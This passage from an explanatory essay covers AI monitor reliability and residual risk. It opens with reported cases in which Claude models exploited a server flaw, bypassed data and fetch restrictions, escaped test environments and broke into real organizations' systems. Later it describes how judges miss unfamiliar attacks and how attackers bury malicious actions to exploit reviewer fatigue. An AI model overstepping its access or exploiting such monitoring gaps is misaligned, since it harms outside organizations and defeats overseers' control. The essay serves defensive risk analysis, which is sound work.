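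Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups this incident with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

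A review of old transcripts uncovered most of these cases (Rijo, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, 2026). Anthropic began that review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems, the earliest in April.

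Those tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on released models, so months without an alarm were no evidence of safety. Two of the three affected organizations hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic couldn't immediately reach the third. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

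Finding the four known incidents is similar to passing four planted tests. Even if the four incidents are treated as independent, the scan's miss rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it ran the scan.

The result covered only incidents of similar or worse severity. The false tip and the other October cases emerged after Anthropic extended its review, which is still unfinished, to less serious behaviour and to tests that gave Claude internet access on purpose. Rijo points out that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so nobody outside Anthropic can use it to calculate a base rate.

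In the July test, Anthropic had a transcript of the run, but no alarm stopped the submission. Anthropic's August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a real-time classifier that blocks unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment, and alerts a human. That description doesn't clearly cover a false tip sent through internet access that the model was supposed to have. According to Rijo, Anthropic's newer tooling blocked every case in the October report, but a test on known cases is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

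### When a record stops applying

A clean record applies only to the combination of agent, tools, users and monitor settings that produced it. A new model can sharply change the base rate of harm. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

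Changing the agent's model can also change the monitor's error rates. Kumar and colleagues replaced their agent's planning model, Qwen3.7-plus, with Claude Opus 5 and kept the same monitor and threshold. The false-alarm rate tripled, and the AUROC fell from 0.828 to 0.717.

Such a change can badly distort an estimate of the base rate. Suppose the false-alarm rate rises from 6.6% to 19.8% and the new agent never fails. An operator who put the old error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula would estimate that the agent fails 37% of its tasks.

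Kumar and colleagues can reset their threshold using only successful runs, so restoring the old false-alarm rate is fairly easy. But their statistical guarantee covers only false alarms. After the reset, the monitor may have the same false-alarm rate as before but miss more failures. Measuring the new miss rate requires failed runs by the new agent.

New tools can let an agent act in ways that the monitor doesn't examine, and new users can bring different attacks and different harmless requests. Operators often give an agent more access because its record is clean, which puts it in conditions that the record doesn't cover.

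A changed threshold is easier to handle if the operator has kept the monitor's scores. The new threshold changes the error rates but not the harm in past actions, so the operator can use the scores to work out which of those actions the monitor would now flag. If the log contains only "alarm" or "no alarm", the operator has to run the monitor on those actions again.

After a modest change to the agent, an operator can count each old action as a fraction of a new one. Counting the 3,000 earlier actions at one tenth raises the limit on the base rate from 0.12% to 1.2%. Another 500 actions by the new agent with no real alarms would lower it to 0.45%, if the monitor still catches 83% of harmful actions. The fraction is a judgement, and it should be close to zero if the agent has new abilities or can reach systems it couldn't before.

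## From residual risk to a decision, with a full example

A company's coding agent proposes to copy a customer database to an outside storage service. The agent found the service's address in a supplier's online documentation, so the address could belong to an attacker. Two language models check the command, and neither flags it. The company has to decide whether to allow the copy or run another check first.

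The example is fictional, and these inputs are illustrative:

- The prior risk is 1 in 500.
- Coverage is 90%. One harmful copy in ten either never reaches the judges or reaches them without the facts they would need to recognize it.
- If the attack is of an unfamiliar kind, both judges miss it 30% of the time.
- A harmful copy costs the company $100,000.
- One more check costs $20 and catches half of the harmful copies that the judges let through.

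The other miss rates are Yang's measurements for the Claude Opus and Claude Haiku judges described earlier. Each judge missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. Applying these rates to database copies is a further assumption.

### Four estimates of one risk

The prior odds are 1 to 499. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 1.1%, which would lower the risk to about 1 in 45,000. The measured joint miss rate is 5.2%, which lowers it only to about 1 in 9,600. The coverage formula raises the overall miss rate to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.052, or 14.7%, and the risk to about 1 in 3,400. For an unfamiliar kind of attack, 30% replaces 5.2% in the formula, so the overall miss rate is 37% and the risk is about 1 in 1,350.

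| Estimate | Overall miss rate | Residual risk | Increase over the row above | Increase if applied alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rates multiplied | 1.1% | 1 in 45,000 | – | – |
| Measured joint miss rate | 5.2% | 1 in 9,600 | × 4.7 | × 4.7 |
| Coverage of 90% | 14.7% | 1 in 3,400 | × 2.8 | × 9.9 |
| Unfamiliar attack | 37% | 1 in 1,350 | × 2.5 | × 27 |

These figures leave out false alarms. The judges wrongly flagged 16 and 18 of 379 harmless actions, so including false alarms would raise each estimate by at most 10%.

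In this order, the measured joint miss rate changes the result most. If the company corrected for coverage first, that correction would raise the risk tenfold, and the joint miss rate would then raise it by only a third. The last column removes the effect of order by applying each correction separately to the 1 in 45,000. The unfamiliar attack has by far the largest effect in that column.

Other inputs change the ranking. With 99% coverage, the coverage correction alone would less than double the risk. If the company replaced the Haiku judge with Yang's set of rules, the joint miss rate would be close to the product of the separate rates, and the coverage gap would account for most of the increase. The 30% matters less if the company doesn't know whether the attack is familiar. If one attack in ten is unfamiliar, the mixture described earlier gives a risk of about 1 in 2,950, close to the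 1 in 3,400 for familiar attacks.

The 30% may be too low. On the other team's shell scripts, each of Yang's three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407 of 558 when requests for review counted as misses. The overlap he reports implies that more than half got past both judges in any pair. A joint miss rate of 55% would put the risk of the database copy at about 1 in 840.

### Is another check worth $20?

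A further check is worth its cost if

$$\text{residual risk} \times \text{harm} \times \text{check's detection rate} > \text{cost of the check}$$

On the first estimate, the check prevents an average loss of about $1, so the company should skip it. The second and third estimates give about $5 and $15, which are still below $20. Only the last estimate, at $37, justifies the check. The decision therefore depends on whether the attack is likely to be unfamiliar, which is the hardest of these questions to answer.

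The rule is a special case of a treatment threshold that Pauker and Kassirer proposed for doctors in the 1970s. As Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, explain, a doctor should act when the probability of disease exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{1}{r+1}$$

where $r$ is the cost of failing to act on a sick patient divided by the cost of acting on a healthy one. For the database copy, failing to check a harmful copy costs the expected saving minus the price of the check, or $50,000 − $20. Checking a harmless copy costs $20. The threshold is therefore $20/$50,000, or 1 in 2,500.

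When harms are hard to price, Nixon and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, to calculate how much worse undertreatment must be than overtreatment to justify treating. A woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so antibiotics are justified only if undertreatment would be at least 16 times as bad as overtreatment. At a residual risk of 1 in 1,350, a check by the company is justified only if missing a data leak would be at least about 1,350 times as bad as checking unnecessarily. A manager who can't put a price on a leak may still be able to make that comparison.

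DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule, under which an AI should pass a decision to a person when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. Their rule assumes that the person always decides correctly, which would lower the company's threshold to 1 in 5,000. They also prove that a consistent bias in the probability estimates, in either direction, raises the expected cost. If the true risk is 1 in 1,350, a company that relies on the multiplied miss rates and skips the check loses an average of $17 per copy. The eight language models they tested applied very different thresholds, so the company shouldn't assume that its agent will ask for help at the right point.

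The check's detection rate must be measured on harmful actions that the judges have already missed. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode let through. At that rate, the $20 check would prevent an average loss of less than $4. To be worth its price at a risk of 1 in 1,350, it has to catch at least 27% of what the judges missed. A quick click on "approve" probably won't catch that many, but phoning the supplier to confirm the address might.

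A catch also has to prevent the harm. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) studied monitors that restart a coding agent when it seems likely to fail. They calculated that a monitor with 90% accuracy could lower the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending on how often a fresh attempt succeeds. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that predict when a robot will fail. In its two main test conditions, it found no evidence that acting on their alarms cost less than never intervening. With the same monitors, replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Neither study is about safety monitors, but the same problem would arise if the company's employee discovered the false address after the copy had finished.

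### The break-even miss rate

The company can also ask how bad the judges would have to be before the check was worth its price. Let $r^*$ be the break-even risk, which is the cost of the check divided by the harm times the check's detection rate. With $p$ for the prior and $f$ for the judges' combined false-alarm rate, the odds formula gives a break-even miss rate of

$$m^* = (1-f)\,\frac{r^*}{1-r^*}\,\frac{1-p}{p} \approx \frac{r^*}{p}$$

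For the database copy, $r^*$ is 1 in 2,500 and $p$ is 1 in 500, so the break-even miss rate is 20%. This rate counts unexamined harmful actions as misses. Since 10% of harmful copies are not examined, the check is worth doing if the judges together miss more than about 11% of the rest. With the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar attacks, that happens when at least 24% are unfamiliar. If the judges examined fewer than 80% of harmful copies, the check would be worth doing even if they caught every harmful copy they examined.

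Reading the log may settle the question for less money than the check. If the log shows that the judges never examined the command, the risk is still 1 in 500 and the check is worth $100. If it shows that they examined the command with all the relevant facts, the risk is 1 in 9,600 for a familiar attack and about 1 in 1,660 for an unfamiliar one, and the company should check only if the attack is unfamiliar.

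The break-even miss rate falls quickly as the possible harm grows:

| Harm | Break-even risk | Break-even overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 250 | None: skip the check even without a monitor |
| $100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 20% |
| $1 million | 1 in 25,000 | 2% |
| $10 million | 1 in 250,000 | 0.2% |

To justify skipping the check in the last row, the company would need coverage above 99.8%. By the rule of three, it would also need about 1,500 independent tests that resemble the attacks it will face, with no joint misses. Few operators could produce this evidence.

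### Limits that work when detection fails

When the possible harm is very large, running the check still leaves a large expected loss. If the harm is $10 million and the risk is 1 in 1,350, the expected loss is about $7,400, and a check that catches half of harmful copies only reduces it to about $3,700. Each further check helps less if the checks tend to miss the same attacks.

Reversibility affects the size of the harm. If an agent deletes records that the company can restore from a backup, the loss is roughly the cost of restoring them. But the company can't take back a leaked database. For irreversible actions, the company needs limits on the agent's actions that work even if nobody notices an attack.

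Suppose the agent's account can export only a tenth of the customer records, which reduces the harm to $10,000. The expected loss is then $20 per copy, even with no monitor. With both judges and no export limit, the expected loss is about $2 when calculated by multiplying the judges' miss rates, but $74 if the attack is unfamiliar. It rises to $200 if an attacker has found a method that both judges always miss.

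The company could also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the open internet, or let it send data only to a fixed list of addresses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. An agent that an attacker has misled then can't get past them by argument.

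Some apparent limits still depend on detection. Anthropic describes "hard deny" rules for auto mode, under which the classifier should never approve sending private data outside, even at the user's request. The rule removes the classifier's discretion, but the classifier still has to recognize that a command sends private data. A network that blocks every unlisted address stops transfers to those addresses whether or not the classifier detects private data.

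*RATION* (2026) describes a system with both hard and soft limits. A fixed program checks each tool call against explicit rules and running totals, and blocks any call that breaks a hard limit. When a call exceeds a soft limit, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that limit by half to avoid repeated interruptions. After six interruptions, the soft limit is more than eleven times its original value, so an operator should use a hard limit for anything irreversible.

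Hard limits are a burden to maintain. According to Anthropic, someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. A configuration mistake can also leave a gap, so the operator should test the limit with a harmless action that it ought to block.

### The cost of interrupting harmless work

At a risk of 1 in 1,350, the company checks about 1,349 harmless copies for every harmful one. The rule above counts the $20 for each check but not the cost of delaying a harmless copy by mistake. Doctors face the same trade-off when a test can produce false positives. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* defines a "test threshold", the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between ruling the disease out and ordering another test. Its formula weighs all four combinations of test result and disease.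 In the company's terms, the check is worth doing if

$$r\,d\,H > C + (1-r)\,f_c\,B$$

where $r$ is the residual risk, $d$ the check's detection rate, $H$ the harm, $C$ the check's price, $f_c$ its false-alarm rate and $B$ the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless copy. If the check wrongly stops 3% of harmless copies and each delay costs $500, the right side rises from $20 to $35, just under the $37 benefit. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it rises to $45 and the check is no longer worthwhile.

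How disruptive an interruption is depends on who handles it. Anthropic says a false alarm in auto mode leads to a single retry by the agent. Asking a person is more disruptive. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that frequent approval requests prevent users from starting a long task and leaving it to run. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more code changes, though people who adopt it may have been more productive anyway.

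Too many requests can also make the reviewer less reliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers scrutinize requests less after repeated approvals, until review becomes a reflex. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 difficult agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

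An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. The simulation assumes a pattern of fatigue rather than using observations of people, but the testers in Anthropic's study did get worse over a session, which supports the general idea.

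When deciding whether to require a check, the company should therefore consider its effect on reviewers' attention as well as the time it takes. Checking a routine copy takes only a few minutes, but it may make a reviewer less likely to notice a dangerous command later.

### A short form for reporting a silent monitor

Medical researchers have a standard 30-item checklist, STARD 2015, for reporting how accurate a test is. Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*. The checklist covers the cut-off and whether the researchers chose it in advance, where and when they found the patients, how they handled unclear results, and the full table of test results against true conditions. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or modifies 18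 items, including ones on datasets and on how researchers evaluated the AI.

Korevaar and colleagues concluded that a checklist alone doesn't do enough to improve reporting, and suggested aids such as templates. Here is a template for a silent monitor, filled in for the database copy. It adds coverage and joint misses, which aren't separate items in the 2015 list.

| Item | Entry for the database copy |
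|---|---|
| What the monitors examined | The text of the command, but not the web page that supplied the address |
| Monitors and threshold | Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges. "Block" and "review" count as alarms, "allow" and "warn" as silence |
| Test set and date | 560 harmful actions from three collections, 2026, with no attacker adapting to the judges |
| Miss rate of each judge | 10.5% (59 of 560), 95% interval 8.1% to 13.4% |
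| Joint miss rate | 5.2% (29 of 560), 95% interval 3.5% to 7.3% |
| Joint miss rate on unfamiliar attacks | 30% (illustrative) |
| False alarms | 18 and 16 of 379 harmless actions |
| Coverage | 90% (illustrative) |
| Prior risk | 1 in 500 (illustrative) |
| Residual risk | 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 1,350 |

The lower end of the residual risk range assumes a familiar attack and a joint miss rate of 3.5%, and the upper end assumes an unfamiliar attack. Both ends treat the prior as fixed. If the prior could be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, the range widens to between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 540. The prior should appear on its own line so that a reader who disagrees with it can redo the calculation.

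The break-even risk of 1 in 2,500 lies inside both ranges, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to buy the check. Reporting only the 1 in 45,000 figure would have hidden that uncertainty.

The threshold line has to cover every possible verdict. If the company treated "review" as silence, the two judges' joint misses would rise from 29 to 35. If a "warn" verdict stopped the command, the miss rates would probably be lower than those in the table. The monitor line should also record the version that answered each request.

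### Errors that the form can reveal

| Error | Sign in the report |
|---|---|
| Multiplying miss rates as if they were independent | The joint miss rate equals the product of the separate rates, with no count of joint misses |
| Counting unexamined actions as cleared | There is no coverage figure, or the log contains fewer verdicts than actions |
| Using a miss rate from another threshold | The report gives only accuracy or AUROC, or the monitor's false-alarm rate in use differs from the rate in the test |
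| Treating zero misses as proof of perfection | The miss rate is 0% with no interval, or the sample size counts repeated runs of the same attack |
| Assuming that new attacks resemble old ones | The only miss rate comes from a random split of the data used to train the monitor |
| Testing a misuse monitor on requests the model would refuse | The test set doesn't record whether the model complied |
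| Taking the prior from a test set | The prior is close to 50%, with no source from real use |
| Confusing the miss rate with the residual risk | The reported risk stays the same when the prior changes |
| Applying old results to a new system | The test is older than the current agent, monitor or tools |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Two monitors' misses can be nearly independent, as they were for Yang's rules and Opus judge, and a prior near 50% may be right for a batch of actions already singled out as suspicious. These signs are reasons to ask for the underlying counts.

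Even a completed form may be based on a biased test set, so the operator still needs to audit a sample of the actions on which the monitor was silent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends these audits, and also recommends recording the monitor's configuration with each verdict. When an audit finds a miss, the operator can use those records to see which version and threshold were in use, and therefore which earlier estimates need correcting.
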